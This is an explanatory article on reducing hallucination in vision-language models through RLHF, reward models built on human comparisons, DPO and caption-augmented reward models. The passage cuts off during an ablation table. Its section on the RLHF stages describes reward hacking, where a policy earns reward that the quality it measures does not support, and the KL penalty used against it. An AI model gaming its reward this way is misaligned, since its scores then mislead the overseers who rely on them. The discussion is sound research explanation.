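# Training vision-language models against hallucination with reward models built on human preferences

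## Hallucination in vision-language models and learning from human comparisons

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts and documents, and ask questions about whatever is in front of a camera. The answers are usually fluent, but quite often they include false statements about the image, such as mentioning a bottle that isn't there or getting a colour wrong. Researchers call these statements hallucinations.

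One remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), comes from the training of text-only chatbots. People choose the better of two answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) extended RLHF to images with a model called LLaVA-RLHF, and asked human judges to prefer the answer with fewer hallucinations.

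### How a LLaVA-type model works

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, the model LLaVA-RLHF is based on. LLaVA's image encoder turns the picture into a grid of vectors, one for each small patch. The encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. A projection layer maps each vector into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model, Vicuna, takes the projected vectors and the user's question and writes the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

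If X is the image, g the encoder and W the matrix of the projection layer, the language model receives

H = W · g(X)

and nothing else of the picture. Any detail that g loses, such as small lettering on a distant sign, is beyond recovery further down the line. Later versions keep the plan and change the parts: LLaVA-1.5, as Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, describe it, has a small two-layer network where the original had a single matrix.

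Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first froze the encoder and the language model and fitted only W, on 595,000 images with captions, until the language model could caption a picture from the projected vectors. Then they trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions with answers, with the encoder still frozen. Both stages trained the model to imitate the example answers by raising the probability of each token, given the image, the question and the tokens before it. The second stage is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Its objective has no term for truth, so it treats a wrong colour like any other departure from the example text.

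### What counts as a hallucination

Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, divide hallucinations into failures of faithfulness, where the answer conflicts with the image, and failures of factuality, where it conflicts with established knowledge, as when a model takes an X-ray of lungs with COVID-19 for one of healthy lungs. Training on human comparisons of image answers aims mainly at faithfulness. In that sense a hallucination is a statement in an answer that the image does not support, whether about an object, an attribute, a count, a relation or the setting. Sun and colleagues give a mistake of each kind from the original LLaVA:

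| Kind | Question | What the image shows | LLaVA's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Is the jam on the bread strawberry? | A slice of toast with no jam | Yes, strawberry |
| Attribute | What colour is the fire hydrant's cap? | Yellow | Red |
| Count | How many oysters are there? | Five | Three |
| Relation | Where is the yellow boat relative to the white yacht? | In front of it | Behind it |
| Setting | Is the photo indoors or outdoors? | Hockey in an indoor ice stadium | Outdoors, on a frozen lake |

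The boundaries between types of hallucination are partly a matter of convention. Chen and colleagues classify a wrong count as an object hallucination, while Sun and colleagues treat counting errors as a separate type. Under the labelling rules of *HalLoc* (2025), an invented object counts as one error, even if the answer also gives it a colour or position. These choices affect any measured hallucination rate, as does the range of types included, and much of the early work measured only object hallucinations.

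Newer vision-language models still hallucinate. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models about objects, attributes and relations, and found hallucination rates of about 39% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6, 27.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 22.5% for GPT-5.2. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the gap between LLaVA-1.6, an open model from early 2024, and the two commercial models from late 2025 is smaller than their difference in general ability would suggest. Larger models don't reliably hallucinate less, either. In *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026), larger versions of InternVL2.5 and LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated about as much as smaller ones or slightly less, while larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL hallucinated substantially more.

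*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tests for hallucination by removing an essential part of an object from each photograph and asking whether the part is visible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could identify the parts, recognising them in 98.3% of the original images, but it correctly answered "not visible" for only 44.1% of the edited ones.

### How fine-tuning teaches a model to hallucinate

Sun and colleagues name two sources of hallucination in supervised fine-tuning, and they call for different remedies.

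One obvious cause of hallucination is training on answers that are themselves wrong. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write LLaVA's 158,000 training examples, using a few human-written ones as patterns. At the time they could give GPT-4 only text, so for each image it received captions and a list of labelled boxes with coordinates. From these it wrote conversations, descriptions and reasoning questions in the tone of an assistant looking at the picture. Its answers could be accurate when the captions and boxes contained the necessary information, but otherwise GPT-4 had to infer, and LLaVA was trained to imitate its wrong inferences. Sun and colleagues report that automatic filters cannot easily remove such errors.

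There is some outside evidence that this data matters. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked several models for a short caption and counted the captions that mentioned at least one absent object. The rate was 32.7% for LLaVA, 13.0% for OSCAR, an older and smaller captioning model, and 3.7% for InstructBLIP, whose training instructions were relatively short and came from a wide variety of public datasets. Li and colleagues suggest the synthetic instructions as a possible reason. The comparison cannot establish this, because LLaVA's captions were more than seven times as long as InstructBLIP's, and a longer caption has more chances to mention an absent object.

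Their analysis of which objects the models invent is more informative. On average, 46% of the objects that LLaVA hallucinated in an image were among the ten most frequent in COCO, the photograph collection behind its instruction data. COCO labels 80 kinds of object, so an even spread would have put about 12.5% in those ten. In pictures with a dining table, 56% of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with one. The model was adding objects that such scenes usually contain.

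The other source of hallucination would remain even if every training answer were correct. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2024), in the conference version of their paper, illustrate it with a photograph of a café menu. A human annotator reads the sign and answers a question about the shop's name with "Roly's Café", but the sign is too blurred for the model to read. Fine-tuning still raises the probability of "Roly's Café". Since the model's input does not determine the name, all that can carry over to other pictures is a habit of giving some specific name when a user asks for one. Careful annotation does not help, because the annotator cannot know which details the model can make out. Better data can fix the errors that GPT-4 introduced, but this habit calls for a signal that depends on the model's own answers, so that "the sign is too blurred to read" can score higher than a confident wrong name.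 This is the main theoretical reason for using reinforcement learning.

Sun and colleagues argue for this mechanism and illustrate it, but they did not isolate it in an experiment. Recent models do behave as it predicts. In the original evaluation of *TRAPSBench* (2026), GPT-5 Pro declined to answer only 7.3% of the questions it should have declined, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 8.3%. But these models had a good deal of training besides imitation, and any of it could have led them to decline so rarely.

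### The three stages of RLHF

RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning, which produces a model that can hold a conversation about an image. The later stages start from this model.

In the second stage people compare answers. Each item consists of an image I, a question x and two answers, with a label for the better one; such an item is a preference pair. Sun and colleagues told their annotators to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations, and to go by helpfulness only if the two tied on that count. A reward model then learns to reproduce the choices. It has the same architecture as LLaVA, except that a final linear layer turns its output at the last token into a single number, the score r(I, x, y) of answer y. Writing y⁺ for the answer that people preferred and y⁻ for the other, training minimises the average over all pairs of

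loss = −log σ( r(I, x, y⁺) − r(I, x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps the difference in scores to a number between 0 and 1, which is the predicted probability that a person would prefer y⁺. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 1.2 and the other 0.4. The predicted preference is then σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If people had chosen the other answer, the predicted preference would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17, and training would have pushed the two scores much harder in the opposite direction. Because the loss depends only on the difference, a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. The training labels also don't mark particular false statements, only which answer people preferred as a whole.

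The third stage trains the vision-language model itself, which in this role takes the name of policy. The policy π answers a fresh set of image questions, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts π to earn more. Sun and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far any one update can move the policy. The quantity to maximise, averaged over images, questions and the policy's own answers, is

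r(I, x, y) − β · KL( π(y | I, x) ‖ π₀(y | I, x) ).

The objective is the reward minus a penalty that grows as the policy's output probabilities drift from those of the starting model π₀. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's answers. If the policy gives an answer with twenty times its original probability, the logarithm is about 3.0. At β = 0.1, the value in Sun and colleagues' experiments, the penalty lowers that answer's reward by about 0.3.

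The KL penalty is subtracted because the reward model only approximates human judgment and is fitted to a limited number of comparisons. A policy trained to raise its score can find answers that the reward model overrates. This is called reward hacking, which means gaining reward without gaining the quality that the reward is meant to measure. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answer that people compared, where the scores are more trustworthy. It protects only weakly against hallucination, because the starting model hallucinates too. An answer can stay very close to what that model would have written and still describe jam on a bare slice of toast. The reward model may also miss the error. It starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, with the same ability to interpret images, and Sun and colleagues found in preliminary runs that it sometimes missed hallucinations in the policy's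 answers.

### Two benchmarks

Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench to measure hallucination in free-form answers. Its 96 image questions cover eight question types and twelve object topics, and they selected questions on which the original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA hallucinated. A text-only GPT-4 compares each answer with a list of the image's contents and a human-written reference answer, and rates it from 0 to 6. Ratings of 0 to 2 mean that the answer contains a hallucination, and differ only in how informative it is. Answers without hallucination get 3 if they are uninformative and 4 to 6 if they are increasingly informative. The average rating can therefore rise while the share of hallucinated answers stays the same.

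POPE, designed by Li and colleagues, measures hallucination with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Each of its three versions asks six questions about each of 500 images, and the correct answer is yes for half of them. The versions choose absent objects at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from objects that usually appear alongside those in the picture, such as skis in a snowboarding scene. The main score is F1, which combines the share of the model's yes answers that are correct with the share of present objects that it confirms. A model that always answers yes scores 66.7, roughly the same as the first LLaVA. Jayakumar and Thilak found that the way an evaluator extracts the yes or no from a model's response can change the score by about six points.

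### Four positions on the training signal

Researchers disagree about how to signal to the policy that an answer is faithful to the image. Some think a reward model trained on human comparisons is enough, provided the people making the comparisons attend to hallucination. Others keep that reward model but also give it facts about the image, such as human-written captions and correct answers, before it scores an answer. Advocates of direct preference optimization (DPO) drop the reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs. A fourth group argues that rewards should check particular claims. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (Min, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, training a checker to identify the statements that the image contradicts and then penalising only the words that make them.

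## The case for a reward model trained on human comparisons

Writing an ideal answer to a question about a picture takes time, and even a correct one can teach the model to guess, as with the blurred café sign. Comparing two of the model's own answers takes less work, because the annotator only has to check each one against the picture and choose the one with fewer false statements. A reward model can learn from a few thousand such choices and then score any number of new answers. Reinforcement learning uses those scores to make the model's bad answers less likely, which imitating good answers does not do directly.

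### Why judge answers instead of writing them

ByteDance, which trained its commercial model Seed1.5-VL partly on human rankings, found that people work much more efficiently when correcting a model's answers than when writing their own. According to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), correction also keeps out examples beyond the model's current ability, which lowers the risk of teaching it to hallucinate. ByteDance gives no figures for either effect.

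Judging answers also has to be easier for the models than writing them, because a reward model starts as a copy of a model that hallucinates and must recognise errors that it would make itself. Madinei, Wen and Eckstein (2026), in *NOBODY Was There*, found this pattern in captions that mention people who aren't in the image. They gave 22 open vision-language models images without people, and 48.8% of the captions mentioned a person, against 12.5% of the captions that humans wrote. They then asked eight of the models to choose between a human caption and a model's caption. When only the model's caption mentioned a person, the odds of a judge choosing it were about 0.13 times what they were when neither caption did. For human judges the ratio was 0.48, so the models penalised this error more than people did, though they often make it themselves. But these models can presumably see that nobody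 is there. If a model hallucinates because it cannot make out the picture, a copy of it will probably judge no better than it writes.

A reward model can also score many more answers than people have compared. In LLaVA-RLHF, a reward model trained on 10,000 human comparisons scored roughly 250,000 new answers.

The argument for reinforcement learning itself is about negative feedback. Each fine-tuning step moves the model's parameters along ∇ log π(y* | I, x), which makes the example answer y* more probable and takes no account of what the model would have said. Reinforcement learning draws an answer y from the policy and moves the parameters along

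(r(I, x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | I, x),

where b is the reward that the policy can currently expect on that question, as estimated by a further network called the value model. Answers that score above b become more likely, and answers that score below it become less likely. Suppose the reward model gives 0.2 to an invented name such as "Rosa's Café" and 1.0 to "the sign is too blurred to read", and b is 0.6. The update then pushes against the invented name and towards the admission with the same weight, 0.4.

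Over many pictures this can teach the policy when a guess is worthwhile. Let a correct name earn c, a wrong name w and an admission of uncertainty u, with c > u > w. A policy that guesses correctly with probability p gains by guessing only if

p·c + (1 − p)·w > u, that is, if p > (u − w) / (c − w).

With c = 1, u = 0 and w = −1, the vision-language model should name the café only if it is right more than half the time. This remedy depends on the reward model scoring wrong names below right ones. If the reward model cannot read the sign either, c and w are equal, and guessing either always scores higher than u or never does. Sun and colleagues credit the idea that imitation teaches guessing to a 2023 lecture by John Schulman, then at OpenAI.

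Two of Sun and colleagues' examples give mixed evidence about hallucination. In the first, the question is about the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, but the motorcycle is parked with nobody on it. LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, and the fine-tuned model answered that it was a man. LLaVA-RLHF answered that the image did not give enough information, but still speculated about the rider. In the second, the question is where a photo was taken, and the photo includes the slogan "Welcome to Houston, Texas". LLaVA-RLHF named George Bush Intercontinental Airport. Sun and colleagues present this as the more helpful answer, but their own reference answer identifies only an airport in Houston, and the city has two large ones.

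### The LLaVA-RLHF pipeline

Sun and colleagues first improved the fine-tuning data. They set aside 60,000 of LLaVA's 158,000 GPT-4-written conversations for the later stages and added text from three human-annotated datasets: yes/no questions from VQA-v2, multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA (many of which need outside knowledge), and Flickr30k captions that link phrases to objects in the photo. They call the model trained on this data LLaVA-SFT+.

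| Stage | Data | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | LLaVA conversations | 98,000 |
| | VQA-v2 yes/no questions | 83,000 |
| | A-OKVQA multiple-choice questions | 16,000 |
| | Flickr30k captions | 23,000 |
| Reward model | Held-out LLaVA conversations, with human comparisons | 10,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | Held-out LLaVA conversations | 50,000 |
| | A-OKVQA multiple-choice questions | 12,000 |
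| | VQA-v2 yes/no questions | 10,000 |

The combination of added data matters more than any one source. For the 7-billion-parameter model, adding only VQA-v2 raised the F1 score on POPE from 76.0 to 82.0, though Sun and colleagues suspect that some of this gain comes from the shared yes/no format. The same addition cut the model's score on LLaVA-Bench, a set of 90 open-ended questions with answers rated by GPT-4, from 81.0 to 30.4, probably because the model had learned to reply in a word or two. With all three additions, it scored 82.7 on POPE and 86.3 on LLaVA-Bench.

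To collect human comparisons, Sun and colleagues took 10,000 of the held-out conversations, removed the last answer from each and had the fine-tuned model write new ones at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero, it would write the same answer every time, leaving annotators nothing to compare. Because the answers come from the model that reinforcement learning will later train, annotators see the kinds of mistakes that model makes.

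The annotators compared responses for hallucinations first and, only after a tie, chose the one that was more helpful or less incorrect. This order is meant to keep them from forgiving a small invention in a rich description, as they might if they only had to name the "better" answer. The instructions define hallucinations as inaccuracies that neither the image nor real-world knowledge supports, and state that an honest assistant should express its uncertainty.

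One of the worked examples shows how fine the judgments can be. It compares two descriptions of a crowded shopping street, one mentioning an Apple store, a car and a truck, and the other a man with an umbrella. The explanation says there is an Apple shop but no Apple store, no vehicles are parked there and nobody is holding an umbrella, so both answers hallucinate, the second less than the first. Another example, about a cat on a couch, contradicts itself. Its label says the first response has fewer hallucinations, but its explanation says the first response hallucinates and the second is factual. If the annotators saw it in that form, it must have confused them.

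Sun and colleagues built the reward model from the fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model. They trained it for only one pass through the data because further passes tend to make a reward model overfit and its scores poorly calibrated. They held out 500 comparisons to decide when to stop. On these, the reward model agreed with the annotators 65% of the time, close to the rate at which annotators agreed with each other. The same reward model scored both the 7-billion and the 13-billion-parameter policies. It was larger than the smaller policy and processed images at a higher resolution, which partly addresses the concern that a reward model shares the weaknesses of the model it scores.

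Sun and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning on the 72,000 questions in the lower part of the table. They used only the first question from each LLaVA conversation because later questions follow answers by GPT-4, some of which contain hallucinations, and a policy that has to continue from a false statement is likely to build on it. This creates a mismatch with the human comparisons, in which annotators judged the last answers of conversations with all the earlier text in view. During reinforcement learning, the reward model could also read captions of the image or explanations of the correct answer, and fixed rules adjusted the reward for correctness and length.

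### One score for honesty and helpfulness

Sun and colleagues separated honesty from helpfulness on the annotation form, an idea taken from text-only work that collects preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They then trained one reward model on the overall winner of each pair. The training data does not record why an answer won, so a pair decided by an invented umbrella is labeled the same way as one decided by a clumsy explanation. The reward model can learn the rule that honesty comes first only as a statistical tendency, and it could well score a long, useful answer with one false detail above a short, accurate one.

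They considered a separate honesty model but left it for future work. The idea followed Llama 2, Meta's text-only chatbot, which had separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. In training, an answer's reward was its safety score if that score fell below a threshold, and for most other answers it was the helpfulness score. An honesty model would work the same way. An answer with a low honesty score would receive that score as its reward, and helpfulness would count only for answers that were honest enough. This would carry the order of the two questions on the form into training, since useful detail could not make up for an invented object. Answers to the first question would supply the labels.

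Sun and colleagues do not explain why they settled on a single reward model, but it had practical advantages. They could train it on all 10,000 comparisons, including those that tied on honesty. It also took up less memory, which mattered because they wanted the policy, its starting copy, the reward model and the value model to fit on one GPU.

### Filtering the training data instead

If a reward model can recognise hallucinated answers, it might be used to clean the fine-tuning data, avoiding the need for reinforcement learning, which is harder to run. Sun and colleagues tried this in a preliminary test. They used their reward model to remove 70%, 50% or 30% of LLaVA's data and fine-tuned a LLaVA model on the rest. The three versions scored 81.2, 81.5 and 81.8 on LLaVA-Bench, compared with 81.0 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA trained on all the data. Scores hardly changed on MMHal-Bench,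 POPE and MMBench, a multiple-choice test of general ability.

They offer two explanations. One is that the model gets no negative feedback, so however clean the examples are, it never learns that something it would have said is false. The other is that their reward model was a weaker filter than the much more capable models that had filtered data successfully in earlier work on text.

If the result was flat because fine-tuning lacks negative feedback, the test supports reinforcement learning and fits the argument that fine-tuning teaches guessing even when every example is correct. If it was flat because the reward model cannot tell good examples from bad ones, its scores are also doubtful as a reward. The test cannot distinguish these explanations. Filtering the same data by hand would have helped, because an equally flat result would have shown that the reward model was not the cause.

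### MM-RLHF: more comparisons, with reasons

LLaVA-RLHF's 10,000 comparisons came from one early model and dealt mostly with everyday photographs. *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, February 2025) presented more than 120,000 human-annotated pairs covering images, video and safety. The group, led from the Chinese video company Kuaishou and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued that earlier human-annotated collections were too small to improve more than a few abilities.

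The researchers began with 10 million questions from existing datasets, including LLaVA-RLHF's. About 84% of the image questions called for short answers, so they sampled long-answer, short-answer and multiple-choice questions in the ratio 4:5:1. They also grouped the images into 100 clusters by visual similarity and sampled from each to keep the images varied. This left just under 30,000 questions, of which 23,763 were about images, 4,235 about video and 1,999 about safety. Strong models of the time, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-VL-72B, wrote the answers. Each image question had four answers, and ranking all four yields six pairs.

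More than 50 annotators worked on the answers for two months, while eight researchers checked quality and sent poor work back. The annotators rated each answer on five-step scales for faithfulness to the image, helpfulness and ethics, and noted a reason for each score. Then they ranked the answers overall and explained the ranking. Questions with long answers took an average of six to eight minutes each, according to Zhang and colleagues. Under the guidelines, annotators weigh all the criteria together in the ranking, whereas LLaVA-RLHF's form puts hallucination first.

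Tied answers produce no preference pairs, so the annotators had instructions for breaking ties. When all the answers were equally bad, they wrote a correct one. When all were equally good, they added deliberate errors to one. Adding errors carries some risk. ByteDance avoided it in its own synthetic data, citing several studies in which reward models learned to spot the traces of editing. Errors added by hand may leave fewer traces, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

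They had considered using a model as the annotator, which would have been far cheaper. One of their examples against it is a geometry question that doesn't give enough information to solve it. Two models attempted a solution anyway, and GPT-4o, acting as annotator, ranked one of the wrong answers first. The human annotators pointed out that the question had no answer. Such cases matter for hallucination because a judge that prefers any attempt to an admission that the question can't be answered will reward guessing.

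#### A reward model that writes critiques

MM-RLHF's 7-billion-parameter reward model makes use of the annotators' reasons. It first writes a critique of the answer and then scores the answer in the light of it. Training combines two objectives,

total loss = critique loss + scoring loss.

The critique loss trains the model to reproduce a written assessment token by token, as in fine-tuning. The annotators' comments were accurate but terse, so GPT-4o expanded them, under instructions to add no new judgments. The scoring loss is the usual one for preference pairs, except that the model scores each answer together with its critique. During training, the model reads the critique based on the annotators' comments, so that its own early mistakes do not mislead the scoring. After training, it writes the critique itself.

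Zhang and colleagues tested each judge on 170 pairs from their dataset to measure what this added. They counted the pairs each judge ordered correctly and the questions for which it ordered every pair correctly.

| Judge | Pairs correct | Questions with every pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 50% |
| Reward model trained on scores alone | 75% | 50% |
| With the annotators' short comments | 79% | 57% |
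| With the expanded comments | 85% | 67% |
| With the expanded comments, and a human critique supplied at test time | 93% | 87% |

The test has only about 50 questions, so the rise from 50% to 67% amounts to roughly eight more correct answers, and the questions come from the same collection as the training data. The last row is still informative. A critique from a person largely gives away the verdict, so a high score is no surprise, but the gap between 67% and 87% indicates that the reward model's main weakness was finding the errors rather than turning a correct list of them into a score.

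The reward model's lead over GPT-4o did not carry over to VL-RewardBench, a benchmark from outside the project. It beat open models ten times its size there, but it chose the better answer in only 50.45% of the hallucination pairs, about chance, compared with 67.6% for GPT-4o. Later reward models score much higher. *Learning What Matters* (2026) reports 79.84% on hallucination for the 7-billion-parameter Skywork-VL-Reward.

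The data behind that model weakens the case that good reward models need human comparisons of image answers. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) lists about 113,000 examples from a dataset called LLaVA-Critic, 83,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, 80,000 pairs of text answers that people ranked, and some 50,000 in-house comparisons about reasoning. The human-ranked pairs contain no images, and an open model supplied the labels in RLAIF-V, so machine labels can evidently replace many human comparisons.

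#### Dynamic reward scaling

Zhang and colleagues did not use their reward model for reinforcement learning. They trained the policy on the human-ranked pairs with DPO, and the reward model decided how much weight each pair should have. In DPO the loss for a pair is

−log σ(s · m), with m = log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)].

Here m measures how far the policy has moved towards the preferred answer and away from the other since training began, and s is normally a constant. At the start m is zero, and the push from each pair is proportional to s. Zhang and colleagues made s depend on the margin δ, the reward model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the other:

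s(δ) = s₀ · (1 + w · (1 − e^(−kδ))).

With the default values, s₀ = 0.1 and w = k = 0.5, a margin of 1 gives s = 0.120 and a margin of 4 gives s = 0.143, so the clearer pair initially has about 20% more influence. The factor s stays between 0.1 and 0.15. A pair that the reward model would have ranked the other way therefore still counts at the basic strength of 0.1, and the human label always determines the direction of the update.

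In their ablation on a fifth of the data, ordinary DPO on the new pairs improved the model, and the scaling improved it further. A method from text-only work, which estimates the quality of a pair from the policy itself, did not help. They attribute this partly to the complexity of multimodal data, which leaves the policy's own signal too weak to guide the weighting.

#### What the training achieved

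Zhang and colleagues tested three small models on 27 benchmarks. The largest, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision, changed as follows.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Wild, quality of conversation | 90.7 | 97.9 |
| WildVision, win rate against other models | 15.2% | 37.2% |
| OCRBench, reading text in images | 62.3% | 69.3% |
| Average rate of unsafe behaviour | 40.2% | 13.9% |
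| MME-RealWorld, high-resolution images (English) | 48.36% | 46.95% |
| MMHal-Bench, average rating (0 to 6) | 3.22 | 4.08 |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | 38.54% | 38.54% |
| Captions that mention an absent object | 44.00% | 41.67% |

The gains in conversation and safety are large. The evidence for hallucination is weaker, though Zhang and colleagues list it among the areas of notable improvement. The average rating on MMHal-Bench rose by 0.86 points, but the model hallucinated in 37 of its 96 answers both before and after training, so the rating must have risen because the answers became more informative. Captions improved a little. The limited progress on hallucination may be because annotators ranked answers on overall quality, and faithfulness was only one of several considerations.

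A further experiment tested the claim that a reward model can replace human annotators on new answers. LLaVA-OneVision wrote eight answers to each question, a reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the resulting pairs. Better reward models gave slightly better results, but all of them fell far short of training on the human-annotated pairs. Zhang and colleagues see two reasons. First, a small model may fail to produce a single correct answer to a hard question in eight attempts, which leaves the reward model no correct answer to select. Second, reward models trained on narrow datasets, such as LLaVA-RLHF's, give poor guidance on charts or mathematics.

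However, the human-annotated pairs also contained answers from much stronger models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human labels. A fairer test would have had people rank the same eight answers that the reward models ranked. As it stands, the experiment is evidence against the hope that a reward model trained on a few thousand human judgments can judge unlimited new answers, at least for small models and questions far from the original comparisons.

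### Human comparisons in more recent training

ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL is a stronger example of the full three-stage method because its reward model scores the policy's own answers during reinforcement learning. Annotators rate several answers to each question on a five-point scale, mark and explain problems such as hallucinations, and pick the answer that would need the least editing to correct. The latest reward model suggests a ranking before they start, which saves time and, according to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report*, makes the judgments more consistent. Some of that consistency could come from annotators deferring to the suggestion, in which case the reward model's mistakes would enter its next round of training data.

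Unlike LLaVA-RLHF's reward model, ByteDance's compares two answers and judges which is better. ByteDance runs each comparison in both orders to cancel any bias towards the first or second position, and found this method more robust than scoring each answer separately. In training, one of the two answers is a reference, either a known correct answer or the best of several attempts by the fine-tuned model. ByteDance also dropped questions on which the reward model gave nearly the same score to every answer, since these would teach the policy little. For mathematics, puzzles and other questions with checkable solutions, rule-based verifiers supply the reward instead. Human preferences still guide the open-ended answers, which include most image descriptions.

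Other recent work records people's reasons for their preferences in more detail. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that covers image, video and audio tasks, requires annotators to name the dimension, such as relevance or coherence, on which one response beats the other. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) instead uses no human labels, on the grounds that multimodal preference pairs are expensive and annotators disagree. Its reward model, a single linear layer on top of a frozen vision-language model, learns in part by distinguishing an image's web caption from altered versions of it.

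What a model learns from comparisons also depends on which errors they cover. In their study of captions that mention absent people, Madinei and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on samples of equal size from nine public preference datasets. Before training, 64.8% of the model's captions of person-free images mentioned a person. None of the nine datasets changed this rate by more than five points, and RLHF-V, whose pairs come from human corrections, raised it to 69.0%. These datasets mostly target false objects and attributes in long answers. Training on pairs that Madinei and colleagues built to target this one error, all judged by vision-language models, lowered the rate to 10.1%. Human choices still played a part, because the researchers had first collected 10,670 of them from 46 people to find out whether people minded the error.

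## The case for showing the reward model captions and correct answers

LLaVA-RLHF's reward model began as a copy of the fine-tuned model, so it is likely to misread the same details as the policy it scores. Sun and colleagues looked for a way to compensate for this.

Anthropic, Meta and other developers of text-only chatbots had kept their reward models useful by collecting new human comparisons of the latest policy's answers. Sun and colleagues objected that this is costly, makes no use of the annotations that already exist for many images, and is not guaranteed to make a reward model better at judging statements about images. The last objection seems the strongest. The cost was not prohibitive, since their 10,000 comparisons cost $5,000, including trials. But a comparison records only which answer people preferred, and a reward model that cannot read a blurred sign gains little from learning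 which reading of it they chose.

Factually Augmented RLHF (Fact-RLHF) instead gives the reward model written facts about each image, taken from existing datasets.

### What the reward model reads

A plain reward model scores an answer using the image and the question. The factually augmented one also receives a block of text, placed between the image and the question.

| Input, in order | Plain reward model | Factually augmented reward model |
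|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image | Image |
| 2 | Nothing | Five COCO captions, or three A-OKVQA rationales |
| 3 | User's question | User's question |
| 4 | Policy's answer | Policy's answer |
| Output | One score | One score |

Human annotators wrote the COCO captions given to the reward model. For multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA, the model instead receives three rationales in which annotators explain the correct option. With this text as c, the score r(I, x, y) becomes r(I, c, x, y), and the loss for a preference pair is otherwise unchanged.

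The preference pairs and their labels are the same as for the plain reward model. The reward model receives the facts both in training and when it scores the policy's answers. If it received them only at scoring, it would not have learned how to use them. In training, an answer that contradicts the captions should lose more often than it wins, so the model can lower its loss by giving such answers lower scores. However, all the human comparisons come from LLaVA conversations, so the reward model presumably trained with captions alone and first received rationales during reinforcement learning.

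The policy never receives the captions or correct answers. It answers from the image and the question, as it must when a user uploads a photograph without captions. If it saw the captions during training, it could copy them and learn little from the image.

Sun and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fast-food sign. The captions identify the place as Javier's Tacos, which serves Mexican food, but the policy cannot read the sign clearly and answers "American Fast Food". A reward model given the captions can detect the contradiction and scores the answer 0.

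Showing the reward model captions fixes a weakness in the argument that reinforcement learning can teach a policy when to guess. If an image shows a sign with a name on it and the captions include that name, the reward model can score the right name above a wrong one even if it cannot read the sign.

Checking an answer against a caption also suits the reward model, because the task is about text and the model's largest part is a language model. The captions cost nothing extra because other projects had already paid for them.

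### Fixed rules for correctness and length

Fact-RLHF also adjusts the learned score with fixed-rule symbolic rewards. An incomplete answer gets −8. An answer with the correct option gets +2, and an incorrect or irrelevant one gets 0. This correctness rule can apply only to the 22,000 of the 72,000 training questions that come from VQA-v2 and A-OKVQA, since the LLaVA conversations have no answer key.

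The length rule is a response to something Sun and colleagues observed in models trained with RLHF, which tended to write longer answers. Users and automated judges may like these, but in vision-language models the extra text tends to contain more hallucinations. The rule is

length term = k · (number of tokens) / 896,

where 896 is the maximum length of an answer and k depends on the type of question. For an answer of 200 tokens, the fraction is 0.223.

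| Type of question | k | Length term for 200 tokens | Effect of 50 more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | −10 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Detailed description | −40 | −8.9 | −2.2 |
| Complex reasoning | +2.5 | +0.6 | +0.1 |

These numbers are large relative to the learned score. If a policy adds 50 tokens to a detailed description, the learned score has to rise by more than 2.2 to offset the deduction. A gap of 2.2 means the reward model predicts that about 90% of people would prefer the longer answer, since σ(2.2) = 0.90. On general questions the corresponding figure is about 64%. On reasoning questions the rule slightly favours longer answers.

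The length term does not depend on the image, so it penalizes a true sentence as much as a false one of the same length. It can reduce hallucinations just by making the policy describe less. Sun and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their benchmark, MMHal-Bench, on which short or evasive answers can score well.

### What the ablation isolates

To find out what the additions contributed, Sun and colleagues compared four versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, all starting from the improved fine-tuning data.

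| Training | Reward model | MMBench | POPE | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | None | 52.1 | 82.7 | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Plain RLHF | 7 billion parameters | 50.8 | 82.7 | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| Plain RLHF | 13 billion parameters | 48.9 | 82.7 | 93.4 | 1.8 |
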